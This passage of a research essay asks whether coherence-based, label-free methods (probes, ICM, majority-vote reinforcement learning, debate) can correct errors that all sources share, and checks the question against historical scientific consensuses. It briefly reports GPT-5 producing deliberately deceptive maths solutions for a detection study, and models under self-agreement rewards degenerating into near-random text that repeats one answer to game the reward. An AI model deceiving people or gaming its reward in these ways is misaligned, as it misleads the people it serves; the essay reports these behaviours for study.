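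Some of the improvement may come from using a better model. For Qwen2.5 7B's answers to the science questions, a probe on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model worked best alone, without the original model's probe. But small second models helped too. A probe on Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.81 and the original probe scored 0.83, but together they reached 0.85. Since the Llama probe was the weaker of the two, that gain must come from differences between the models.

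The second model helps only if it represents the first model's error differently from a right answer. If both models have learned the same falsehood, both will represent it much like a right answer, and combining their probes will add little. Tan and colleagues also trained the probes with an answer key, which would contain any error that everyone shared.

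## Does training a model for coherence correct shared errors or entrench them?

Voting and probing don't change a model. Developers can also train a model on the labels that fit together best, or reward it for agreeing with its own most common answer. Such training can correct an error if the model already encodes a more accurate answer, but otherwise it tends to make the model more confident in the error.

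### How internal coherence maximization works

Wen and colleagues call their algorithm internal coherence maximization (ICM). It starts with unlabelled claims and a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict text. It then searches for a set of labels D with a high score:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels. The algorithm hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other labelled claims, and records the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the hidden label. P(D) is the sum of these logarithms. It approaches its maximum, zero, when the labels follow a pattern the model can use to predict them.

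I(D) counts contradictions. For factual questions and mathematics, the only rule is that two different answers to the same question cannot both be true. Without any rule, labelling every claim "true" could score well, because each label would be easy to predict from the rest. The number α, initially 50, sets how much predictability matters relative to contradictions.

There are far too many possible labellings to try them all, so the algorithm builds one up gradually:

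1. Label a few claims at random, typically eight.
2. Pick a claim and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given the other labels.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keep the pair with the highest score.
4. Accept the change if it raises U. If it lowers U, accept it with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.
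5. Return to step 2, sometimes picking a claim that already has a label.

The search can revisit old labels, so it can recover from bad initial ones. Accuracy on one task fell only moderately when all the initial labels were wrong. After the search, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels or put them in its prompt as examples.

### Two labellings without contradictions

Suppose the algorithm has to label four claims, which answer two questions. The probabilities in this example are invented.

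| | True labels | Misconceptions | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use only a tenth of their brains | False | True | True |
| People use almost all of their brains | True | False | False |
| Lightning never strikes the same place twice | False | True | False |
| Lightning can strike the same place twice | True | False | True |
| Contradictions, I(D) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of each label, given the other three | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
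| P(D), in natural logarithms | −0.42 | −0.89 | −2.77 |
| U(D), with α = 50 | −21 | −45 | −139 |

All three labellings pass the logical check. The mixture scores worst because it follows no pattern. This is an advantage over contrast-consistent search, whose loss would not distinguish between the three.

The misconceptions score fairly well because they follow a pattern. Someone who saw three labels that all marked popular myths as true would expect the fourth to do the same. Only the model's predictions, 0.9 against 0.8, put the true labels ahead. A model trained on texts that repeated both myths and never corrected them could easily have these numbers reversed, and the search would then favour the myths.

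### The case for the method

The table shows how accurate Llama models were after training on labels from ICM, the correct labels, or labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already trained extensively on human feedback. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and the models had to judge whether a solution was right.

| Task | ICM labels | Correct labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
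| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Guessing a blog author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | not reported |

On the gender task, people were right only 60% of the time. A fourth task was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot responses. ICM's labels led to 68.0% accuracy on that task, compared with 65.5% for crowdworkers' labels.

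Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The algorithm labelled 5,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then trained the assistant to earn high scores. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 4 Opus graded both this assistant and one trained in the same way from human labels. The two did about equally well on average, though the ICM version was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code.

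This is good evidence that the method is practical, but weaker evidence about shared errors, because the experiment did not test whether either assistant held false beliefs. People also chose the standard by telling the model to look for the more "helpful, harmless, and honest" response.

The TruthfulQA result is the best evidence that coherence can correct errors. The questions invite common misconceptions, so a method that returned popular opinion would do badly. The pretrained model answered about 60% of the questions correctly when asked directly, and ICM raised this to 91% without outside labels.

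However, the people who wrote TruthfulQA knew the right answers. The corrections therefore existed in writing before Llama was trained, and its training corpus very probably contained many of them. If so, texts in the corpus disagreed and the better ones were right, so this was not an error that every source shared. This is an inference, since Llama's training data is not public.

The corpus may even have contained the benchmark. Wen and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, partly because the models did little better than guessing when asked directly. That is weak evidence, because ICM is meant to bring out information that direct questions miss, which could include memorised answers.

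ICM did no better than guessing when nothing in the model pointed to the right labels, as in the test with poems about the sun. With a shared error, it could do worse, because the model would have learned to prefer the wrong label.

Another experiment suggests how errors might survive training. Wen and colleagues made sets of labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed mistakes. Models given these labels performed substantially worse than models given ICM's. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes are probably ones the model was already inclined to make, and training on them would reinforce them.

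Good outside labels can also add information that training for coherence does not provide. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but the one that combined Claude 4 Sonnet with 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

### Coherence as short description

Why should labels that predict one another be true? Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a mathematical answer. They define the coherence of a set of answers as:

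coherence = log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ p(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model assigns to one answer given the earlier ones. The terms add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. The negative of this sum is the number of bits needed to record the answers using the model's predictions, so a set is coherent when the model can compress it well. ICM's score is closely related, but it predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

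In the example about brains and lightning, suppose the model gives the true set of labels a probability of 33% and the misconceptions 15%. The true set then takes 1.6 bits to record and the misconceptions take 2.7, so coherence favours the true set.

Favoring coherence can also mean rejecting the most likely answer to a single question. Qiu and colleagues imagine a model predicting which sauces someone uses. Mustard is likelier than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%), and ketchup is likelier than mayonnaise on fries. But the most coherent pair is mayonnaise on both, which has a probability of 30%, compared with 17.5% for mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. In principle, the same effect could lead a model to reject a popular error that fits badly with everything else.

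The theory includes a guarantee. Suppose someone has N correctly labelled examples and chooses the answers that best combine matching those labels with being easy to compress. If the true answers to all the questions take B bits to record, then with probability 1 − δ:

accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N], where G = 2B + log₂ e

With 10,000 labelled examples and δ = 5%, accuracy is guaranteed to be at least 80% if the true answers take 100 bits to encode. The guaranteed minimum falls to 37% at 1,000 bits and to zero at 2,500 bits. The guarantee is only useful if the pretrained model can already predict the true answers fairly well.

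Qiu and colleagues prove that a particular lower bound on accuracy is highest when the model's predictions are as close as possible to the process that generates the correct labels. They argue that a pretrained language model is the best available approximation of that process because it has learned from the largest sample.

They acknowledge that this result concerns the worst case, assumes some labelled examples, and doesn't show that coherence beats other methods in practice. They offer only a conjecture, with an informal argument, about when maximising coherence alone achieves the same thing.

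### What "accuracy" means in the guarantee

In this theory, accuracy means agreement with the answers that the label-generating process produces. Suppose that process is the biological literature of 1955, in which "human cells have 48 chromosomes" is labeled correct. A model trained on that literature approximates it very well, so a strong guarantee of accuracy would guarantee that the model agrees with the error. Qiu and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it seems to follow from their definitions.

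One could define the correct labels as the true ones, even where the literature is wrong. Suppose the model gives the true human chromosome count, 46, a probability of one in 1,000. Recording that answer then takes about 10 bits, while recording the false one takes almost none. Coherence favours the false answer unless other answers make up the 10-bit difference. But 10 bits spread over thousands of questions barely affect the guarantee, so overall accuracy could be high while the chromosome answer stayed wrong.

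Qiu and colleagues discuss whether their method might settle on something coherent but false, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that the pretrained model has learned a great deal, so a theory that contradicts this knowledge scores badly. They also expect models that reason better to notice less obvious contradictions. This reply works well for conspiracy theories, which most reliable texts contradict, but poorly for a mistaken consensus that those texts support.

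The historical argument made by Qiu and colleagues supports the same distinction. They say that ideologies later recognised as wrong, such as the moral defence of slavery, almost always turned out to be incoherent with new observations. Those observations came from outside the original set of beliefs. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the available signals are enough to single out the truth.

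Their experiments offer some support for using coherence to detect deception. GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. When a much weaker model, with 0.6 billion parameters, evaluated the solutions directly, it assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive ones. But when the weak model was given other solutions on the same topic, its predictions improved more for honest solutions than for deceptive ones.

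Qiu and colleagues suggest that a deceptive solution fits less well with related material because it has to leave out true statements that would expose it. This would not apply to an honest mistake that everyone shares, because the related material would contain the same mistake.

They also used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to search for more coherent answers to GSM8K problems. The model's average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires an answer key. The researchers warn that pushing coherence too far can reduce accuracy.

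### Rewarding the majority answer

A more direct way to train for coherence is to reward a model for agreeing with itself. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, samples 64 answers to each question and treats the most common one as correct. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The method then updates the model and repeats the process.

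The method produced large gains in mathematics but did serious damage in some later experiments. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it on several smaller models.

| Model | Test | Before | After | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 12.9% | 40.2% | Zuo and colleagues |
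| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500, competition mathematics | 46.7% | 83.4% | Zuo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA, graduate-level science | 29.1% | 27.7% | Zuo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro, mathematics questions | 72.4% | 76.1% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro, mathematics questions | 53.6% | 46.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro, mathematics questions | 39.5% | 10.9% | Wang and colleagues |

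MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so the smallest model ended up close to guessing.

Some of the early gains may have little to do with mathematical ability. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, compared with 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. Training raised its score on the easiest problems to 71.2% and cut its average response from about 2,340 tokens to 620. The model could probably already solve many of these problems but failed to finish its answers or present them properly.

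### Why scattered mistakes do less harm

At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right. Zuo and colleagues explain that the model's wrong answers were scattered. Suppose the right answer is 12, and ten attempts give 15 three times, 12 once and six other wrong answers once each. The majority label, 15, is wrong, but the six other wrong answers correctly get no reward, so six of the ten rewards are right. If nine attempts gave 15 and one gave 12, all ten rewards would be wrong.

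The 92% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the model's answers were right only about 13% of the time, so giving every answer a reward of zero would have been correct about 87% of the time. In both versions of the example, the only answer that earns a reward is wrong, so training still favours it, though less strongly when the answers are scattered. Any improvement has to come from questions where the majority is right, or from general habits that carry over between questions.

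He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe the effect on a single question mathematically. If p is the probability of the majority answer, training fully on the current rewards would change it to:

p′ = p × e^(1/β) / [p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p]

Here β controls how strongly the training holds the model near its previous behaviour. The formula multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is right. If this factor is 2, three updates raise a probability of 60% to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. In practice, each update moves the probability only part of the way to the value the formula gives. He and colleagues proved that if the majority answer stays the same and every update raises its probability, the model ends up giving that answer every time.

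They saw this pattern when they trained a small model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems. In 22 cases, training only made the model more certain of the answer it initially preferred, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The training rewarded confidence rather than agreement with a majority, but the theory covers both.

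Training on wrong answers did sometimes help the model with other problems. He and colleagues trained it on six problems where the reward mostly went to wrong answers, and it learned to solve two others. However, the same kind of training had already corrected the model on both of those problems in the earlier test, so choosing them favoured a positive result.

### When accuracy rises and then falls

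*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compared majority rewards with rewards based on the correct answers. On two of the three training sets, the majority rewards worked about as well. On the third, DAPO, a collection of about 17,000 problems, accuracy on other tests at first rose just as fast. It peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of what training with correct answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed.

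As accuracy fell, the model's reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. A model that always gives the same answer agrees with itself perfectly, so it earns the highest possible reward. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping the training before accuracy collapses, but they use a small set of questions with known answers to decide when.

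He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five kinds of reward that a model can calculate for itself. Even with the most stable settings they found, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps. Training on small datasets was much safer.

Average accuracy can also improve while models get worse at individual questions. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem through training in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, using three models and two sets of mathematics problems. They classed 21.6% of the problems as degraded and only 0.7% as newly learned. Most of the improvement came from problems that the models could already solve some of the time.

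For Llama 3.2 3B on MATH-500, average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, although 53.8% of the problems counted as degraded. Many of these must have become less reliable without failing entirely, since accuracy could not have exceeded 46.2% if the model had failed them all. Still, among the problems that ended up degraded or had always been wrong, the right answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the last third.

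Lin and colleagues track how often the majority answer to a problem changes between training steps, as a warning sign that needs no answer key. The majority changes often while answers compete and rarely once one is dominant. Their method reduces rewards during the unstable period, protects minority answers with sizeable support, and often skips problems where a contested answer has become dominant. It cut the share of degraded problems for the Llama model from 60.2% to 28.0%.

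A shared error would produce far fewer warning signs, because if a wrong answer dominates from the beginning, the majority answer never changes. The method does slightly reduce the reward for answers that have never had competition, but these include the model's correct answers to easy questions.

As with voting, drawing more samples cannot correct the majority answer when the model's most probable answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that identifying such errors generally requires outside supervision, and that a wrong but decisive majority may look highly reliable.

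Their own training method makes gentler updates when the vote is close. With it, the smallest model scored 45.3% on the MMLU-Pro test where it had collapsed to 10.9%. But the method by design places more trust in large majorities, which is the wrong response to a shared error.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly describes consensus as a training signal with "no independent guarantee of correctness". One remedy is to check answers with something other than the model's opinion. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a popular wrong answer gains votes in every round until an outside tool checks the candidates and the right answer wins.

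### Consistency checks and debate

People can also use coherence to supervise a model by looking for contradictions in what it says. This is valuable because it requires no answer key. A contradiction proves that at least one of the statements is false, but not which one.

When two statements conflict, the rule for choosing which to give up can entrench an error. The version of ICM that Wen and colleagues used for the Claude assistant keeps the label in which the model is most confident and changes any labels that conflict with it. Suppose a model trained on texts up to 1955 is 99% confident that human cells have 48 chromosomes and 80% confident in a report that a normal cell had 46. If someone added a rule that the two claims conflict, the algorithm would keep the consensus of 48 and reject the observation of 46.

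The absence of contradictions proves much less. Someone might check the same model by asking how many pairs of chromosomes a human cell has and how many chromosomes a sperm cell carries. Both answers would probably be 24, which is consistent with the incorrect total of 48. These checks would expose the error only if it had not spread to the related answers.

Debate is a more active way to look for contradictions. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and respond to each other, often in front of a judge. Qiu and colleagues cite experiments in which debate made models more accurate. They show that debate can be understood as a search for coherence, in which each side repeatedly revises its argument in light of the other's. In their idealised version, the debate tends towards pairs of arguments that the model finds jointly probable, without adding any new information about the world.

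Debate might help with a shared error if the corpus contains neglected evidence against it. A debater assigned to argue that humans have 46 chromosomes would have a reason to cite Painter's remark that his clearest cells showed only 46, which a vote or a probe would probably miss. The judge would have to decide whether a few clear cells outweigh dozens of published counts of 48. A judge trained on the same literature would probably choose 48 unless it could request new evidence, such as a better photograph.

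## What exposed the errors in overturned scientific consensuses?

Voting, debate and training for coherence all work with what the sources already contain. In each of these four historical cases, scientists found a shared error only after someone used a different kind of evidence. The cases differ in why the sources had agreed. In the first, every calculation used the same wrong number.

### The charge of the electron

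Robert Millikan, an American physicist, measured the electron's charge by watching tiny charged drops of oil move through air. A drop falls at a steady speed v when the drag of the air balances its weight. The drag depends on the air's viscosity, η, so the speed gives the drop's radius. Leaving out small corrections:

r = √(9ηv / 2ρg)

Here ρ is the density of the oil and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Millikan then switched on an electric field E, which pulled the drop upwards at speed u. The charge on the drop is:

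q = 6πηr(v + u) / E

Since r is proportional to the square root of η, the calculated charge is proportional to η^1.5. Millikan's figure for the viscosity was about 0.4% too low, which made his charge about 0.6% too low. In 1917 he reported (4.774 ± 0.005) × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units. The correct value is 4.803 × 10⁻¹⁰, so he was wrong by nearly six times his stated uncertainty. Measuring more drops could not have revealed the error, because he used the same viscosity figure to calculate every drop's charge.

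The error also spread to other quantities. Physicists divided the charge carried by a mole of electrons, which they knew from electrolysis, by Millikan's figure to get N, the number of particles in a mole. From N they calculated the distance between neighbouring atoms in a crystal of rock salt:

distance = ∛(M / 2ρN)

Physicists used the electron's charge, measured with oil drops, to calculate Avogadro's number. From that number, the mass of a mole of salt and the density of a salt crystal, they calculated the spacing between the crystal's atoms, which let them use crystals to measure the wavelengths of X-rays. A charge that is 0.6% too low makes Avogadro's number 0.6% too high and the wavelengths 0.2% too short. The resulting figures agreed with one another, but they all depended on the oil-drop measurement of the charge.

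In 1925, Arthur Compton and Richard Doan measured X-ray wavelengths without a crystal by reflecting the X-rays at a very shallow angle off a surface ruled with fine lines, whose spacing they could measure directly. More precise versions of this experiment gave wavelengths about 0.2% longer than the crystal values. In 1928, the Swedish physicist Erik Bäcklin worked backwards from the wavelengths and obtained a charge of about 4.79.

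Physicists did not immediately attribute the discrepancy to the oil-drop experiment, because the theory of the ruled grating might have been wrong, or real crystals might have been too imperfect for the calculation. In 1932 the physicist Shiba proposed that the accepted value for the viscosity of air was wrong, and new measurements later in the decade supported him.

Earlier estimates of the electron's charge varied far too much to reveal Millikan's error of 0.03. Max Planck had derived 4.69 from the radiation of hot bodies, and Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger had found 4.65 from radioactivity. Erich Regener, using a similar method to theirs, had found 4.79, which was closer to the true value than Millikan's figure.

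### Did later results creep upwards?

In a 1974 speech, the physicist Richard Feynman said that each new measurement after Millikan's was slightly higher than the one before, until the values settled at the right number. In his account, physicists who got a result well above Millikan's looked for reasons to reject it, but looked less hard when their result was close to his.

| Year | Source | Charge (10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units) |
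|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan, oil drops | 4.774 ± 0.009 |
| 1917 | Millikan, oil drops | 4.774 ± 0.005 |
| 1928 | Bäcklin, X-rays | about 4.79 |
| 1929 | Raymond Birge, recommended value | 4.770 ± 0.005 |
| 1941 | Raymond Birge, recommended value | 4.8025 ± 0.0010 |
| Today | Defined value, converted | 4.8032 |

The value Birge recommended in 1929 was slightly lower than Millikan's, and his next one was much higher, so these values don't show a steady climb. The rise came mostly from a new method and a corrected viscosity, rather than from a long series of oil-drop experiments with slightly higher results each time.

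Feynman may still have been right about how physicists treat unexpected results. Discarded measurements rarely appear in journals, so this short list cannot show how many there were. Birge also stayed close to Millikan's value in 1929, when Bäcklin's higher value was already available.

Millikan's overconfidence was not unusual. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared past measurements and recommended values of physical constants with later, more accurate ones. They found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors, and they compared this with the overconfidence psychologists find when people estimate uncertain quantities.

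In 1941 Birge recommended a value of 299,776 ± 4 kilometres per second for the speed of light and wrote that it had reached "a fairly satisfactory 'steady' state". The correct value is 299,792, so the error was four times the stated uncertainty. Several experiments in the preceding years had given similar low values, which made the figure look secure.

Averaging makes this kind of overconfidence worse. Suppose that each measurement has a random error of typical size 10 and that all of them share an error of 16. Averaging 25 measurements cuts the random error to 2, so an error bar based on scatter alone would shrink to a fifth of its size, but the typical total error falls only from about 19 to 16.

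### The number of human chromosomes

Biologists who counted 48 human chromosomes looked at cells themselves instead of all relying on one faulty measurement. But the cells were hard to read, and the biologists knew what number to expect.

Most early counts of human chromosomes used thin slices of testis tissue. The chromosomes were tangled, so two could look like one, or a bent one could look like two. Slicing could also cut through a cell and leave some chromosomes out. In 1912 the Belgian biologist Hans von Winiwarter reported 47 in men and 48 in women. Painter at first hesitated between 46 and 48, then settled on 48. Much of the argument in the 1920s was about whether men had 47 or 48, so most of the scientists who disagreed were choosing between two wrong numbers.

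Better slides did not correct the error at once. In 1952 T. C. Hsu, a biologist in Texas, described how a dilute salt solution makes cells swell and spreads their chromosomes apart, which should have made counting much easier, but he still reported 48. His result suggests that expectation, as well as technique, affected the count, and the historian Malcolm Kottler argued in 1974 that both had helped the wrong number persist.

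A Swedish group came closer in 1955, when Eva Hansen-Melander, Yngve Melander and Stig Kullander repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes in liver cells from human embryos. They suspended the work because they could not find the other two chromosomes they expected. Their counts did not appear in the published papers, so the literature showed more agreement than researchers' observations supported.

Later that year, Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan cultured lung cells from embryos, used a drug to stop them dividing at the stage when chromosomes are most compact, and swelled and flattened them. Almost every cell they could see clearly had 46 chromosomes. When they published the result in 1956, they were reluctant to declare 46 the human number, and they described the Swedish group's unfinished work.

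Charles Ford and John Hamerton in Britain soon found 23 pairs in the testis cells of adult men. This was strong confirmation because a peculiarity of cultured embryo cells could not have produced the same number in adult testis cells. Painter's remark about his clearest cells had been a warning sign since the 1920s, but researchers could not tell how much weight it deserved until they had clearer cells.

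### The age of the Earth

In the 1860s, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, published two calculations that started from different facts and seemed to agree that the Earth was fairly young.

The calculation for the Earth used the fact that mines get warmer with depth. Kelvin assumed that the planet had begun at the temperature of molten rock and had since cooled as a solid body, losing heat only by conduction. The increase in temperature with depth near the surface becomes gentler as such a body cools, so it indicates the body's age:

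age = T² / (πκG²)

T is the difference between the starting temperature and the surface temperature, κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock, and G is the increase in temperature with depth. Kelvin used 7,000 degrees Fahrenheit for T, 400 square feet a year for κ and one degree for every 50 feet for G. These figures give an age of about 98 million years. Because the inputs were uncertain, he allowed a range of 20 to 400 million.

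For the Sun, Kelvin asked how long its fuel could last. Chemical burning would have run out within thousands of years. Gravity could provide far more energy, because matter heats up as it falls together. For a sphere of uniform density with mass M, radius R and light output L:

lifetime = (3/5) × (gravitational constant × M² / R) / L

Modern figures for these quantities give about 19 million years. Kelvin allowed for a denser centre and other uncertainties, and concluded that the Sun had probably lit the Earth for less than 100 million years.

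Geologists had assumed longer timescales. In 1859 Charles Darwin estimated that erosion of the Weald, a region of southern England, had taken about 300 million years, but he removed the figure from later editions of *On the Origin of Species*. According to the historian Joe Burchfield, many geologists then adjusted their estimates towards 100 million years. Because Kelvin had influenced these estimates, they were not independent support for his. By the end of the century Kelvin had lowered his figure to between 20 and 40 million years, and many geologists refused to accept the new figure.

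The two calculations contained different mistakes. The one for the Sun left out nuclear fusion, which nobody knew about. Kelvin's figure for the Earth was wrong mainly because he assumed that heat moved no more easily through the deep interior than through the crust. His ignorance of radioactive heat, which people often blame, mattered less. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry pointed out that if heat moved much more easily through the interior, the crust would stay warm from below for far longer, and the Earth could be billions of years old.

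Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter revisited the argument in 2007 and concluded that Perry had found the main flaw and that adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's model would hardly have changed his answer. Perry needed no new discovery, so part of the error was detectable at the time. Kelvin's two calculations both assumed that he had included all the important processes. He knew that this was a risk, and made his conclusion about the Sun conditional on there being no unknown source of heat.

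Radioactivity provided a way to date rocks that did not depend on heat. Uranium turns into lead at a steady rate, so the proportion of lead in a mineral indicates its age. In 1907 the American chemist Bertram Boltwood used this method to estimate the ages of minerals, which ranged from about 400 million to more than 2 billion years. His figures were rough, but even the lowest was at the top of Kelvin's original range. In 1956 Clair Patterson used lead in meteorites to date the Earth to 4.55 billion years, close to the figure scientists use today.

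### Hormones and heart disease

The fourth error came from comparing groups of people who differed in more than the treatment. By the 1990s, many studies had found less heart disease among women who took hormones after menopause. In 1991 the Nurses' Health Study, which had followed more than 48,000 postmenopausal American women for up to ten years, reported that current users had 44% less major coronary disease than women who had never taken hormones.

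Nobody had assigned the hormones at random, and the women who took them tended to be healthier, wealthier and better educated, and to see doctors more often. This is an example of confounding, in which a third factor affects both who receives a treatment and who becomes ill.

Suppose that a drug does nothing. Each year, 2 in 1,000 healthy women and 6 in 1,000 less healthy women have a heart attack. If 80% of users but only 40% of other women are healthy, the rates are:

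users: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 per 1,000

other women: 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.4 per 1,000

The useless drug appears to cut heart attacks by 36%. A hundred studies would agree on this figure if women everywhere chose the drug in the same way. Researchers adjusted for differences such as smoking, but they could adjust only for what they had measured, and some relevant differences are hard to measure.

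Several published studies contained warning signs. In 1985, one study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* found much less heart disease among hormone users, while another in the same issue found more cardiovascular disease. In 1987, Diana Petitti and colleagues reported that users also had fewer deaths from accidents, suicide and homicide. Hormones are unlikely to prevent homicide, so this suggested that users and non-users differed in other ways. A 2002 review by Linda Humphrey and colleagues found that the apparent protection disappeared in studies that accounted for social and economic status.

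Randomised trials removed the difference between the groups. In 1998 a trial in 2,763 women who already had heart disease found no overall benefit from hormones. The Women's Health Initiative randomly gave 16,608 mostly healthy women either a placebo or a combination of oestrogen and progestin. Its researchers stopped this part of the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the overall risks exceeded the benefits. Women on hormones had 29% more coronary disease, or about 7 extra cases a year for every 10,000 women. The uncertainty range for that increase was 2% to 63%, so the trial was better evidence against the expected protection than for a particular amount of harm.

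Confounding may not explain the whole disagreement. The women in the trial were 63 on average, while women in the earlier studies had often started hormones soon after menopause. Those studies also included many women who had taken hormones for years, so they could miss harm that occurred early in treatment. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study as if it had been a trial, comparing women who had just started hormones with women who had not. This removed most of the conflict with the trial. Some of the shared error therefore came from how researchers had analysed the data, and a better method could have reduced it using the same records.

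### Most consensuses do not fall

Reversals like this are common when researchers test established medical practices. Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and reported in 2013 that 363 of them had tested an established practice. The results contradicted the practice in 146 cases (40%), supported it in 138, and were inconclusive in 79. In 2019 a group that included Prasad identified 396 reversals in about 3,000 trials from three leading journals.

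The 40% figure can't be read as the share of all medical practices that are wrong, because researchers are more likely to run an expensive trial on a practice they doubt than on one like splinting a broken leg, and journals may prefer surprising results. Many of these reversals also did not overturn agreement among several sources, since a practice can become standard because of one weak study or a plausible theory.

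The same problem affects the four historical cases more severely, since they are in the sample only because the consensus was overturned. Warning signs are easy to find once we know which claim was false. Suppose scientists agree on 1,000 claims, of which 20 are false, and the record contains neglected contrary evidence for 18 of the false claims and half of the 980 true ones. Nearly all the false claims then have this warning sign, but only 18 of the 508 claims that have it, or 3.5%, are false.

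Historians can't know how useful warning signs are unless they also count them among consensuses that survived. In 1913, for example, the French physicist Jean Perrin listed more than a dozen ways of estimating the number of molecules in a mole. The results roughly agreed, and later work has confirmed them. Someone looking for errors could still have cited the differences between the results as a warning sign, since they were much larger than Millikan's 0.6% error.

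We know about the errors in overturned consensuses because someone eventually had a method that could reveal them. A false consensus that no existing method can expose is still accepted as true, so the known cases probably make shared errors look easier to discover than they are.

### Could a model trained on old text find the error?

Historical cases show what scientists did, but nobody can rerun them using a probe or a vote among models. Researchers could approximate a rerun with a language model trained only on text from before a discovery, by applying the label-free methods to claims from the time and scoring the results with modern knowledge. No published study appears to have done this. The closest work either uses models whose training data included the corrections or tests something other than truth.

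*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a current model to play a historical character, as if its knowledge ended earlier, does not reliably remove what it learned about later events. The problem is worst when the later knowledge bears on a question only indirectly, as a modern estimate of the Sun's age bears on the age of the Earth.

Sturgeon and colleagues found that their historical characters also gave up outdated beliefs easily. After training on in-character answers, Llama stood by the period's false claims only 14% of the time when challenged, compared with 65% for claims accepted both then and now. More intensive training in a character's outlook raised the 14% to 62%, but also made the model deny modern facts more often. On the probe's scale from false (0) to true (1), this training moved the period's false beliefs up by 0.12, compared with 0.05 for the lighter training.

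De Bernardis tried to push a modern model towards an old consensus by training Qwen2.5 7B further on astronomy from before Copernicus. Another language model then classified the retrained model's continuations of 112 prompts.

| Share of continuations | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the sky with old ideas such as celestial spheres | 35.2% | 65.4% |
| Clearly put the Earth at the centre or at rest | 8.2% | 15.9% |
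| Clearly say that the Earth moves or orbits the Sun | 21.4% | 2.7% |

De Bernardis argues that the training mainly changed how often the model used the old framework, rather than the position it took within it. About 24% of the old-style continuations were Earth-centred both before and after training. However, the share in which the Earth moved fell from 12.7% to 2.2%, so the position changed in that respect. The experiment did not examine the model's activations, so the model may still encode modern astronomy while writing less about it.

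Training from scratch on old text avoids this problem in principle. Levine and colleagues trained talkie on books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931, the cutoff for expired American copyright. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913. About 98% of that text is books from Harvard's library, some of them scientific, and only 0.13% is papers from the Royal Society.

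| | talkie | TypewriterLM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13 billion | 7.2 billion |
| Size of the corpus, in tokens | 260 billion | 54 billion |
| Events before the cutoff that the model described and dated correctly | 34.5% | 6.2% |
| Events after the cutoff that it described correctly, with or without the date | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Harder school science questions | 35.6% | 27.9% |

The figures for events come from versions trained to answer questions, and the figures for science come from versions trained only to predict text. Most of the science questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Some may require knowledge from after the cutoff. Even so, a model that does little better than guessing may not have learned the scientific consensus of its time. If it failed to prefer the accepted answer, it would more likely be because it hadn't learned that answer than because it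 had recognized that the answer was wrong.

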